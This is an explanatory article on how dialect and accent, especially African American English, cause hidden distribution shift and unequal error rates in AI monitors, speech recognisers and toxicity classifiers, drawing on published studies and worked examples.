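# Dialect, accent and hidden distribution shift in AI monitors

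## Monitors, dialects and distribution shift

An AI monitor scores speech, text or behaviour and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Online platforms use monitors to find abusive posts, companies run them over recorded phone calls, and AI developers use them to check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. Most monitors learned from examples that were mostly in the standard variety of a language. When a speaker uses another dialect or accent, the monitor's errors can change in number and kind, and a single accuracy figure for the whole test set will often not show this.

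### How a monitor works

A monitor uses a model to score an input, such as a recording, a post, a prompt or a log of an AI agent's actions. The score is often between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that harm is more likely. If the score passes a threshold the operator set in advance, the system raises an alert. The alert may block the item, send it to a human reviewer or record it.

A change of dialect can move a prompt across a filter's threshold, as Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) show in *Not Safe for All*. They tested NSFW-T, an open-source filter that checks written prompts before they reach an image generator and flags any that score above 0.5. A prompt describing a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on the sheets scored 0.07 and passed. They then described the same scene in African American English (AAE), a variety that many African Americans speak, using phrases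 such as "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets". That prompt scored 0.69, and NSFW-T flagged it as toxic.

Several otherwise different kinds of monitor share the four steps. Speech monitors usually transcribe a recording with automatic speech recognition (ASR) and score the transcript, so a transcription error can become a scoring error. Moderation classifiers score text for harm. The OpenAI Moderation API, for example, gives a separate score for each category of harm. Guard models, which are often language models themselves, check an AI system's inputs or outputs. Activation probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input instead of its words.

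### Two kinds of error

A monitor can flag something harmless or let something harmful through. Kim and colleagues ran NSFW-T on 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach. The rates they report correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 1,587 (correct alert) | 629 (miss) |
| Harmless prompt | 374 (false positive) | 2,026 (correct pass) |

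The monitor flags 374 of the 2,400 harmless items, so its false positive rate is 15.6%. It misses 629 of the 2,216 harmful items, so its miss rate is 28.4%. Instead of the miss rate, many papers give the true positive rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

A change of dialect can have the same effect as lowering a monitor's threshold. The monitor then misses fewer harmful items and flags more harmless ones. When Kim and colleagues gave NSFW-T AAE versions of SAE prompts, the average score rose by 0.13 on the harmful prompts and by 0.14 on the harmless ones. The miss rate fell to 11.9%, and the false positive rate doubled to 32.4%. At the same threshold, the filter was stricter for people who wrote in AAE than for people who wrote in SAE.

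This does not happen with every monitor. On the same prompts, the OpenAI Moderation API flagged almost no harmless ones in either variety, but its miss rate on harmful ones rose from 70.0% to 73.1% in AAE. An audit of false positives alone would not have detected that increase.

GPT-5.4 wrote the AAE prompts, and no native speakers checked them. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate them back into SAE and found the meaning and toxicity almost unchanged. This result supports comparing the two varieties, but it doesn't show that AAE speakers would write this way.

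### Dialect, accent and variety

Linguists use "variety" as a neutral word for any form of a language, including the standard form. *Dialects, Standards, and Vernaculars* (Wolfram and Schilling, 2015) defines a dialect as a variety shared by a regional, social or ethnic group of speakers. By this definition, everyone speaks a dialect. An accent is the pronunciation side of a dialect, as Northeastern University linguist Adam Cooper explains in Northeastern Global News' *Where do accents come from?* (2023). The long vowel in a Southerner's "my" is part of an accent, while "I might could do that" is a feature of the dialect but not the accent because it involves sentence structure. People who speak English as a second language also have accents, which speech monitors have to handle too.

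SAE is harder to define than its use as a baseline suggests. The United States has no academy that rules on correct usage. Wolfram and Schilling find that American listeners judge speech to be standard mostly because it lacks stigmatised grammar, such as double negatives, so speakers from Michigan, New England and Arkansas can all count as standard speakers despite their different vowels. Listeners agree about speakers at the extremes but disagree about many in between. Sorting a study's material into "SAE" and "AAE" therefore makes the boundary look sharper than it is in real speech.

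### African American English

AAE is also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and African American Language (AAL). Some people speak it natively and others as a second variety. It varies somewhat by region but has a shared core. Another name, Ebonics, became notorious in the 1990s after the school board in Oakland, California, decided to take the variety into account when teaching Standard English. Linguists responded to the ridicule that followed with the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which describes the variety as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", meaning that its grammar permits some forms and excludes others. Three features of AAE illustrate these rules, and speech recognisers make errors around all three.

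Consonant cluster reduction drops the last consonant of a group at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'" and "cold" becomes "col'". According to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, reduction affects clusters in which both consonants are voiced, like "nd", or both are voiceless, like "st" and "pt", but not the mixed cluster "nt". Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, summarise research showing that speakers reduce a cluster more often before a consonant than before a vowel. They also reduce the cluster in "wind" more readily than the one in "guessed", where the final sound marks the past tense. Other varieties of English have cluster reduction too, at different rates.

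The null copula is the absence of "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "she happy" or "they walking too fast". AAE speakers can leave the verb out only where SAE speakers could shorten it. SAE has "she's happy", so AAE can have "she happy". SAE speakers can't shorten the verb at the end of "I know where she is", so AAE speakers keep it there. AAE speakers also keep the past forms "was" and "were", and almost always keep "I'm" and "it's".

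Habitual "be" carries a meaning that SAE has no special verb form for. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. An outsider would be unlikely to guess some of the rule's consequences. According to the APiCS Online chapter, "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical, but the same sentence about one particular pool is not, because a single pool stays in one place and its being there cannot recur.

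According to the University of Massachusetts, Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student, tested whether children understand habitual "be". She showed them a picture of two *Sesame Street* characters, with Cookie Monster sick in bed without cookies while Elmo ate some. When asked "Who be eating cookies?", white children tended to point to Elmo and Black children to Cookie Monster. When asked "Who is eating cookies?", the Black children chose Elmo. At five or six, they already distinguished what someone does regularly from what someone is doing now.

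### Distribution shift

A model's test results predict its performance in use only if the data it meets in use resemble the data in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets afterwards. In their survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues write X for the inputs and Y for their correct labels. Without shift, the joint probability P(X, Y) is the same in both places. Since

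P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X),

a change can enter through the mix of inputs, P(X), or through the relation between an input and its correct label, P(Y | X).

Covariate shift occurs when only the mix of inputs changes. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a system trained to recognize dogs from photographs taken on grass, which then meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right answer is still "dog". Concept shift occurs when the relation between input and label changes, so that an answer that used to be right becomes wrong. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models what students know, treats concept shift as perhaps the hardest change to adapt to, because that relation, P(Y | X), is what a classifier tries to estimate.

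Dialect causes covariate shift whenever people say the same harmless thing in a form that was rare in the monitor's training data. "She happy" and "she is happy" deserve the same label, and so do the two descriptions of the unmade bed. AAE is rare in training text. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate by Deas and colleagues that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections used to train language models. The same work found that common quality filters remove AAE more often than mainstream English. Researchers' habits may add to this. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language (Technology) is Power* that language researchers often describe non-standard usage as "noisy text" and try to normalise it.

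Habitual "be" can cause concept shift, where the correct label for the same words depends on the dialect. For example, a family helpline might use a monitor to alert staff when someone in the house is drinking at that moment. SAE speakers generally take "he be drinking" to mean that he is drinking now, so a monitor trained on their labels would learn to raise an alert when a caller says it. In AAE, the sentence describes a habit, and the man may be sober during the call.

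Vocabulary can cause the same trouble. *DialectGen* (2025), a study of image and video generators, trains the text encoder to treat a dialect word like its SAE equivalent. Some dialect words also have an ordinary SAE meaning, and this training alone could make the encoder represent that meaning less accurately. The method adds a second training term that penalises the encoder for moving away from its original outputs.

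Whether "he be drinking" is a case of concept shift depends on what the monitor receives as input. If it receives only those three words, two labels are defensible, and more examples of the phrase alone will not show which one applies. If it also receives the rest of the call, the caller's grammar may make the meaning plain, and the problem is again covariate shift, in which the inputs are unfamiliar. The remedy for covariate shift is more varied training data. Concept shift requires context, and to use that context the monitor may have to infer which variety of English a person speaks.

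Monitors around language models also undergo distribution shift for reasons unrelated to dialect. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), Sandoval and Topcu point out that traffic changes over time and that the organisation deploying a classifier may draw the line of acceptable content in a different place from the training data. A classifier's confidence does not reliably fall when shift makes it less accurate. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), researchers trained a safety classifier on a model's embeddings, the numerical representations it computes from text, then gradually displaced those embeddings to imitate updates to the model. At the largest displacement, predictions made with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time.

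### How an average hides a group

Take a monitor with a false positive rate of 15% on SAE and 32% on AAE, close to what Kim and colleagues measured for NSFW-T. The overall false positive rate depends on p, the share of harmless items that are in AAE:

overall rate = (1 − p) × 15% + p × 32%

Suppose the developer's test set is 5% AAE, and a customer then installs the monitor where 60% of the traffic is AAE. For 10,000 harmless items in each place, the figures are:

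| | Test set (5% AAE) | Deployment (60% AAE) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE items flagged | 1,425 of 9,500 | 600 of 4,000 |
| AAE items flagged | 160 of 500 | 1,920 of 6,000 |
| Overall false positive rate | 15.9% | 25.2% |

The monitor is the same in both columns. On the test set, its overall error rate is within a percentage point of its SAE rate, so a developer who looks only at the overall rate has no reason to suspect a problem. The higher error rate for AAE was already present in the test data, but it was hidden because the group was too small to move the average much.

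Tracking a monitor's scores after deployment helps with part of this problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes a detector that compares the distribution of recent scores with the distribution at calibration and raises an alarm when they drift apart. If the share of AAE text jumped from 5% to 60%, the detector would probably raise an alarm, because AAE text tends to score higher. But if AAE speakers made up 5% of a site's users from the first day and stayed at 5%, the scores would not drift, and the monitor would keep flagging about a third of those users' harmless messages.

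Kim and colleagues produced a real case of the same kind. They trained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T only on SAE prompts, then tested it on SAE and five other dialects. They grouped the test prompts by dialect and by whether they were harmful. Average accuracy was 95%, but accuracy on the worst group was 68%. The worst-group figure varied widely across ten training runs.

Splitting the results into only "standard" and "non-standard" would also have hidden large differences between dialects. NSFW-T's false positive rate was 44% for Chicano English, 32% for AAE, 21% for Colloquial Singaporean English, 16% for Indian English and 8% for Jamaican English. The average of the five is 24%, which is three times the rate for Jamaican English and just over half the rate for Chicano English. Mojarad and Tang find a similar problem within a single dialect, AAE. Larger or better-trained versions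 of the speech recognisers they tested made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with cluster reduction and the null copula did not consistently shrink.

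## How dialect features cause speech recognition errors

If a recogniser turns "he be comin'" into "he became", a speech monitor scores a sentence the caller never said. Recognisers make more errors on AAE and many accents than on the standard variety. Researchers have traced some of these errors to specific pronunciation and grammar features. They are less sure how much of the gap those features explain, partly because recordings of different groups were often made in different places and with different equipment.

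### Sound evidence and word expectations

A recogniser has to choose among many word sequences that could fit a stretch of audio. In the classic design, an acoustic model estimates how well the sound fits each candidate, and a language model estimates how likely that sequence of words is in the first place. If A is the audio and W a candidate sequence, the system picks the W with the highest value of

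P(A | W) × P(W).

Suppose a speaker reduces the final consonant cluster of "test" and says "I passed the tes'". The sound matches "Tess" better than "test", say with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. But a language model might give "test" a probability of 0.01 after "I passed the", and "Tess" only 0.0002. Multiplying the two numbers for each word gives 0.002 for "test" and 0.00012 for "Tess", so the system correctly outputs "test".

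Reduced words need a language model's help because they are short, and short words often differ from other words by a single sound. "Tes'" has 21 such neighbours, including "guess" and "ten", according to Mojarad and Tang (2025) in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*. They ran the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 over 34 hours of interviews with AAE speakers in Washington, DC, with and without an added language model. The language model cut errors on the words they tracked from 12,734 to 8,283, and cases where the system output a neighbour of the right word fell from 1,006 to 277. It would probably help less on a new phone call, because they trained it on transcripts that included the same interviews. Even with that advantage, the system made more errors when speakers used reduced pronunciations.

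A recogniser can also make errors because it favours word sequences that are likely given its training data. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) used perplexity to measure how predictable some AAE phrases were to GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". A recogniser with the same preference will tend to add the verb that the speaker left out, or to output some other more likely sequence.

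Kaldi, an older open-source toolkit, uses separate acoustic and language models. Wav2vec 2.0 maps audio to letters and can run without a language model. OpenAI's Whisper does the work of both models with a single network, which generates text piece by piece from the audio and the text it has produced so far.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of these errors is the word error rate (WER). Researchers align the machine's transcript with a human one and count the words that the machine replaced (S, for substitutions), left out (D, for deletions) and added (I, for insertions). They then divide by N, the number of words in the human transcript:

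WER = (S + D + I) / N

The AAE sentence "They walking too fast" has a null copula. A person who transcribes it as spoken writes four words, so N is 4.

| Machine transcript | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They walking too fast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| They are walking too fast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| They working too fast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| They were talking too fast | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

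Adding "are" and turning "walking" into "working" each count as one error in the word error rate, although only the second changes the speaker's meaning. An added "are" also raises the rate more in short utterances, by 25 percentage points in one of four words but only 5 in one of twenty.

Error counts also depend on the human transcribers' conventions. Most of the studies below use the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews with African American speakers. Its transcribers leave out verbs that the speaker left out, but they use standard spelling for words with reduced pronunciations. A system is therefore marked wrong if it adds an "are" the speaker left out, or if it writes "tes" for a "test" pronounced that way.

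Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, compared Whisper's WER on CORAAL with a computed measure of similarity in meaning. The two measures mostly agreed, but 247 of the 766 utterances with a WER above 80% still had at least moderate similarity to the human transcript. WER is therefore only a rough guide to the harm done to a monitor, which depends on whether the wrong words affect the classifier's score.

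### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke and colleagues made the best-known measurement of the racial gap. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The interviews with Black speakers came from CORAAL and were recorded in Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. Those with white speakers came from a separate project in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. After matching for age, gender and length of recording, the researchers had 2,141 snippets from each group, averaging 17 seconds.

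The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was large in every system, from Microsoft's (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers) to Apple's (45% and 23%). Black men had the highest rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. WER exceeded 50%, which makes a transcript close to useless, for 23% of snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of snippets from white speakers.

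The word error rate (WER) also varied with how much AAE people used. A linguist counted dialect features in 150 of the Black speakers' snippets and divided by the number of words. Princeville had the highest density, 0.19 features per word, and the highest median WER, 38%. Washington followed with 0.088 and 31%. Rochester, with 0.047, had a median WER of 20%, close to the 18% and 15% of the two California sites. A monitor's error rate for "Black callers" would therefore depend a good deal on which callers were included.

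These systems are now more than six years old, so the figures are useful mainly as a baseline. The study's more lasting question is whether pronunciation or grammar causes the errors.

### Pronunciation and grammar

Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap in errors between Black and white speakers to pronunciation. They found that the systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words each group used. Under three public language models, human transcripts of the Black speakers' snippets were easier to predict overall (a perplexity of 45 against 55 with GPT-2), probably in part because they contained fewer different words. The researchers then compared 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Averaged over the five systems, WER on these phrases was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white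 speakers.

Pronunciation, including rhythm and pitch, is therefore enough to produce a gap of about two to one. But the phrase test provides little evidence about grammar, because a phrase qualified only if speakers from both groups had used exactly the same words, which excludes nearly all distinctively AAE grammar. Grammatical features were also rare in the snippets that the linguist coded, averaging 0.5 per snippet compared with 3.5 for pronunciation features. A grammatical feature could therefore cause many errors wherever it occurs and still barely change the average error rate.

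The literature review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) describes a 2020 study in which Martin and Tang tested Google's commercial recogniser and Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech on habitual "be". They varied the amount of surrounding speech, the speaking rate and the noise. Both systems did worse on habitual "be" than on other uses of "be", though Google's did better than DeepSpeech. Errors also spread to nearby words. Words before the "be" had the stronger influence, which Martin and Tang attributed to language models that use only preceding context.

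Wassink and colleagues (2022) studied four ethnic dialects in the Pacific Northwest and linked one recogniser's errors to a set of regular pronunciation features. These features accounted for up to 20% of the errors, leaving most unexplained. Consonant cluster reduction was the most frequent source of errors related to African American English.

Neither study could show what happens when both kinds of feature occur in one sentence, as they do in ordinary speech. The errors might multiply if a misheard word removes context that the system needs to recognize the next one.

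### Two features in the same sentence

Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested this with cluster reduction and the null copula. They used 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from all eight parts of CORAAL, recorded between 1966 and 2019. Each utterance contained a word that could undergo cluster reduction, a place where standard English requires "is" or "are", or both. They could therefore compare reduced words with fully pronounced ones, and utterances that omitted the verb with utterances that kept it.

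The study used five open-source systems as released. Two were versions of Kaldi, one trained on 250 hours of speech and the other on 2,500. Two were versions of wav2vec 2.0 of different sizes, trained on the same data, which included 960 hours of audiobooks. The last was the smallest English-only version of Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet.

| System | Overall WER | Extra WER with null copula | Odds ratio for the cluster word |
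|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | 9.7 points | 2.14 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 2.16 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9% | 11.1 points | 1.93 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1% | 13.0 points | 1.56 |
| Whisper, tiny | 28.5% | 11.7 points | 1.23 |

An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of an exact transcription of a word are twice as high when the speaker pronounces the whole cluster as when they reduce it. The extra WER for the null copula is calculated from the 2,706 utterances with no cluster that could complicate the comparison.

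Leaving out the verb raised word error rate (WER) by about 10 to 14 points in every system. Cluster reduction mostly harmed recognition of the reduced word. Its largest estimated effect on whole-utterance WER was 3.2 points, and in four of the five systems the effect disappeared once the analysis counted each utterance once.

To explain why a missing verb does so much more damage, Mojarad and Tang suggest that all these systems depend on familiar word sequences, which a null copula changes. Cluster reduction changes the sound of one word but leaves the sequence intact, so a system that uses context well can often restore the word. The weak effect in Whisper fits this account. So does an experiment they cite by Magaro and colleagues, in which a large Whisper model and two other recognisers beat human listeners on coherent sentences but merely matched them when the surrounding words were scrambled.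 The explanation remains a hypothesis because the five systems differ in architecture, training data and decoding.

When both features occurred together, their effects added up. If the null copula raises WER by 12 points and a reduced cluster raises it by 2, an utterance with both should have a WER about 14 points higher. Adding a term for compounding did not improve the statistical model for any system, either for the utterance's WER or for exact transcription of the cluster word. Of 30 such tests across the full data and its subsets, one was significant, about what chance would produce.

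The result does not firmly establish that the effects add. The estimates would allow a combined effect up to 8 points smaller than the sum, or up to 4 points larger. Cluster reduction also hardly changed the WER of an utterance, so it had little effect that could compound with that of a missing verb. The evidence from single words is better, because cluster reduction clearly affected them in four of the five systems. There too, the reduction and a missing verb elsewhere in the utterance each separately lowered the odds of an exact transcription.

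If the effects of dialect features are additive, auditors can test a monitor on one feature at a time and get a fair estimate for sentences that contain several. So far, this has been shown only for one pronunciation feature and one grammatical feature. Two grammatical features, such as a null copula and habitual "be", might well interfere with each other, and Mojarad and Tang leave that question for future work.

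Their comparison of systems suggests that better overall accuracy may not solve the problem by itself. The larger wav2vec 2.0 model's overall error rate was 5.8 points lower than the smaller one's, but its penalty for the null copula was higher, at 13.0 points instead of 11.1. Training Kaldi on ten times as much speech lowered its overall error rate by only 1.1 points, and its null copula penalty rose from 9.7 to 13.6. The researchers did not test whether these increases were statistically reliable. In Whisper, the most accurate of the five systems, the null copula penalty was about 40% of the average WER.

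The estimates for cluster reduction rely on software that decided whether each word was reduced by checking which of two pronunciations fitted the audio better. On a sample of 2,714 words, the software agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with the other 41% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Cluster reduction is evidently hard to judge by ear as simply present or absent. Random mislabelling usually makes a real effect look smaller, so the measured effect could be too small. It could also be too large, because wav2vec 2.0 often seemed to write "tes" for a reduced "test", which counts as an error although it matches the sound.

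How much a feature matters over a whole phone call depends on how often it occurs as well as on its effect per sentence. Cluster reduction is very common in AAE and the null copula is less frequent, but Mojarad and Tang did not estimate how many errors each causes in running speech.

### Newer systems and other accents

Five systems, the best of them a very small Whisper model, are weak evidence for claims about recognisers in general. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison for accents, covering 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual. Its eight datasets cover people who speak English as a second language and speakers of regional accents in the British Isles, but not speakers of AAE.

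For each dataset, the accent gap is the word error rate (WER) of the accent with the highest average WER minus that of the standard accent. Averaged over the four years, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English against southern British English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream American readers of *The Little Prince*. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those, the British Isles collection, it then widened over the most recent releases, back to its average for the whole period.

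Choosing the worst accent in each dataset makes the gaps look larger than a typical speaker would experience. With only 16 systems, the statistical test could also miss a slow decline. The data do show that improvement has been unsteady. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, WER on one set of sentences rose by 65 points between a Whisper model and MMS, which Meta released in May 2023 to cover more than 1,000 languages. The systems came from different developers with different aims, so this was not a single product getting worse. Still, a company that replaces the recogniser inside its monitor with a newer one could cause a similar drop in accuracy without noticing.

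Developers' own tests make that easier to miss. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English benchmarks in these systems' technical reports, and only 12 used data chosen with accent diversity in mind. Mainstream American English was always present, so developers would notice before release if a new system got worse on it, but they might not notice if it got worse on Vietnamese-accented English.

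### Differences between recording sites

Much of the evidence on AAE is open to a serious objection, because researchers recorded different groups at different sites, in different years and with different equipment. If the recordings of AAE speakers are poorer, a recogniser will make more errors on them whatever the dialect. Li and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance", where provenance means the origin of a recording.

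Their main case is Princeville, the town with the highest error rate in the 2020 study. Whisper had a word error rate (WER) of 56% on the Princeville interviews, against 25% to 27% on interviews from two places in Georgia. Interviewers in Princeville had used tape, while those in Georgia had used professional digital recorders. The researchers then found a documentary, shot with professional equipment, in which Black residents of Princeville talk about their town. On 316 utterances from the documentary, Whisper's WER was 29%.

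That is a drop of 27 points for speakers from the same small town, which suggests that sound quality accounts for much of Princeville's unusually high error rate, but I would not attribute all of the drop to the microphones.

People may speak more formally for a film crew than in a long interview, and an editor picks the clearest passages. The film is also public on YouTube, so it could have been in Whisper's training audio, which was collected from the internet.

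Princeville's language also differs from that of the other sites. Li and colleagues trained small language models on each site's transcripts and tested them on the others, and Princeville's transcripts were the hardest to predict for all six models trained elsewhere. Princeville has both the densest dialect and some of the poorest recordings, so the CORAAL interviews alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

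Koenecke and colleagues knew that the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette but thought this was unlikely to affect their main results. The interviews in Washington and Rochester were digital, like those in California. Washington, which supplied 39 of the 73 Black speakers, had a median WER of 31%, against 18% and 15% at the two California sites. Rochester had almost no gap, and its speakers used the fewest AAE features. So a gap remains without the tapes, though it is probably smaller than 35% against 19%, and it still varies with the amount of dialect. This comparison can't rule out the effects of other differences between the projects, such as microphones or interviewing methods.

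*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems. All of its speakers came from the Pacific Northwest, and one project recorded them to a consistent standard. They all said the same list of words in the frame "write ___ today", which removes differences in grammar and vocabulary. The researchers tested the 2022 versions of four commercial systems on 16 speakers: four African American, four white, four Chicano and four from the Yakama, a Native American people of Washington State.

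The mean word error rate was 15% for the white speakers, 20% for the African American speakers, 21% for the Yakama speakers and 23% for the Chicano speakers. The gap between African American and white speakers was 10 points for both Apple's and Google's systems, 2 points for Amazon's and zero for IBM's. With four people in a group, one unusual speaker can shift the average noticeably. Still, region, equipment and word choice can't explain these differences, and the larger studies found differences in the same direction.

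Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vowel differences, such as the merger that makes "pin" and "pen" sound alike, but their evidence for this is weak. Of the 1,854 errors in Apple's transcripts of the African American speakers, they counted only 13 that coincided with the three features they tabulate. The study gives better evidence that a gap exists in matched recordings than about which sounds cause it.

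*Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI note-taking for nurses, describes a test of four speech recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients in US home care. All four did significantly worse for Black patients than for white patients. Because these recordings came from one kind of visit, they are less likely to differ by site than interviews from separate research projects.

The objection also applies to the newest feature-level results. Mojarad and Tang acknowledge that null copulas are unevenly spread across CORAAL's sites and that their models include no term for site, so part of the 10 to 14 points may come from the recordings. Their models do give each speaker a separate baseline, and since speakers belong to particular sites, this should account for some, but not necessarily all, of the difference in sound quality between sites.

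Poor audio and unfamiliar dialects can both lead a deployed monitor to raise false alerts, which harm the person on the call in either case. Better microphones would help with poor audio, and more varied training speech would help with unfamiliar dialects.

### Training on selected dialect speech

Most proposed fixes add training speech from the affected speakers, but this can go wrong. Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on part of CORAAL, and its average WER on the rest fell from 34% to 27%. They had split the collection by utterance, so the same speakers could appear in both the training and test portions. On the Princeville film, the further training raised Whisper's WER from 29% to 82%. It had evidently fitted Whisper to CORAAL rather than to AAE in general.

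Improving a speech recogniser may not remove all the errors in systems that use its transcripts. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that score how well tutors talk to students. Black tutors showed higher-quality teaching talk than white tutors on human transcripts, but this advantage was no longer evident on machine transcripts because the classifiers were less accurate for Black tutors. Training the recogniser further on Black speech reduced the bias in the transcripts and in the scores, but did not remove it.

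In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) at Google tried to avoid the mismatch between interviews and real use by finding dialect speech in the kind of audio their product receives. They started from a recogniser for short voice searches. Only 5% of its human-transcribed training queries came from southern states, and a classifier labelled only 2% of those as African American English (AAE).

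They built that classifier from about 20 hours of CORAAL, 23 hours of AAE from YouTube, and recordings of other American speakers. It scores how likely a recording is to be AAE. The team ran it over a large store of untranscribed searches and kept those that scored at least 0.7 and came from either the South or one of the 70 largest metropolitan areas. This gave about 8.4 million utterances, equal to 1.8% of the original training data. A larger model transcribed these utterances, and the team used them to train the recogniser further.

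The table gives the word error rate (WER) on a test set of mainstream American English and one of African American English (AAE) from the South. The relative gap is the difference between the two rates, divided by the mainstream rate.

| Further training | Mainstream WER | AAE WER | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| All selected speech | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| Southern speech only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |
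| Large-city speech only | 5.4% | 6.3% | 16.7% |

With all the selected speech, WER fell by half a percentage point for AAE speakers and did not rise for mainstream speakers, and the relative gap shrank by more than a third. Southern speech alone helped AAE speakers more than large-city speech did, with little more than half as many utterances, so the choice of data mattered more than the amount. Garg and colleagues report that southern speech reduced the gap most, to 10.9%, but part of that reduction comes from worse results for mainstream speakers, whose WER rose from 5.2% to 5.5%. AAE speakers did slightly better with the full selection. An audit needs both groups' error rates as well as the gap, because the gap can shrink when results get worse for the better-served group.

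Better guesses about wording account for only part of the gain, because WER for AAE also fell from 2.1% to 1.8% on two- and three-word sequences that occurred in both test sets, while the mainstream rate rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. In one example, the original system transcribed "car" as "cough", and the retrained one got it right. The improvement was smaller on a second test set, from the large metropolitan areas, where AAE WER fell from 6.6% to 6.4% and the mainstream rate rose from 4.3% to 4.4%.

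Short searches are easier to recognise than long conversations, and a WER of 6% is far below anything in the interview studies, so the same method might produce a larger or smaller gain on recorded calls. The same classifier chose both the training speech and the test speech. It found 95% of the AAE in a checked set of 100 queries, but only 31% in the full labelled set. Garg and colleagues therefore measured the half-point gain only on AAE that sounds enough like the classifier's examples for it to detect, and not for the speakers it misses.

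## How text classifiers come to treat dialect as a sign of harm

A monitor can raise a false alert on dialect even when it has the speaker's exact words. Most text classifiers learn from posts that people labelled as harmful or harmless. If a dialect is more common among the posts labelled harmful, the classifier can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm. Researchers call such a surface trait a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data even though the label is not about that trait.

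### How a dialect word gains weight

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 posts in AAE and 9,000 in SAE and pays people to label them. They label 700 of the AAE posts (70%) and 1,800 of the SAE posts (20%) as harmful. The AAE word "finna", which means "about to", occurs in a tenth of the AAE posts, whatever their label, and in none of the SAE posts. It therefore appears in 70 of the 2,500 harmful posts and 30 of the 7,500 harmless ones:

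P("finna" | harmful) / P("finna" | harmless) = 2.8% / 0.4% = 7

A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence multiplies the odds of harm by 7 each time "finna" appears. If a harmless post would otherwise score 0.10, which is odds of 1 to 9, adding "finna" raises the odds to 7 to 9 and the score to 0.44. A second dialect word with the same statistics raises the odds to 49 to 9 and the score to 0.84, above a threshold of 0.5.

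"Finna" is equally common in harmful and harmless AAE posts, so it carries no information about harm within them. The factor of 7 comes entirely from the difference between 70% and 20%, and the classifier learns the same weight whatever caused that difference. Annotators may have misread harmless AAE posts, or the developer's search terms may have mostly brought in AAE posts with swear words in them. Some of the difference could also be real.

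### What annotators know about the writer

The best-known evidence on annotators comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Sap, Card and colleagues examined two sets of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000, both labelled by crowdworkers. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), using a language model built from 60 million tweets and census data on the places those tweets came from. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger set.

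They then trained a classifier on each set and compared its errors on AAE tweets and "white-aligned" tweets, whose wording is typical of white users.

| | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller set: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger set: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger set: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

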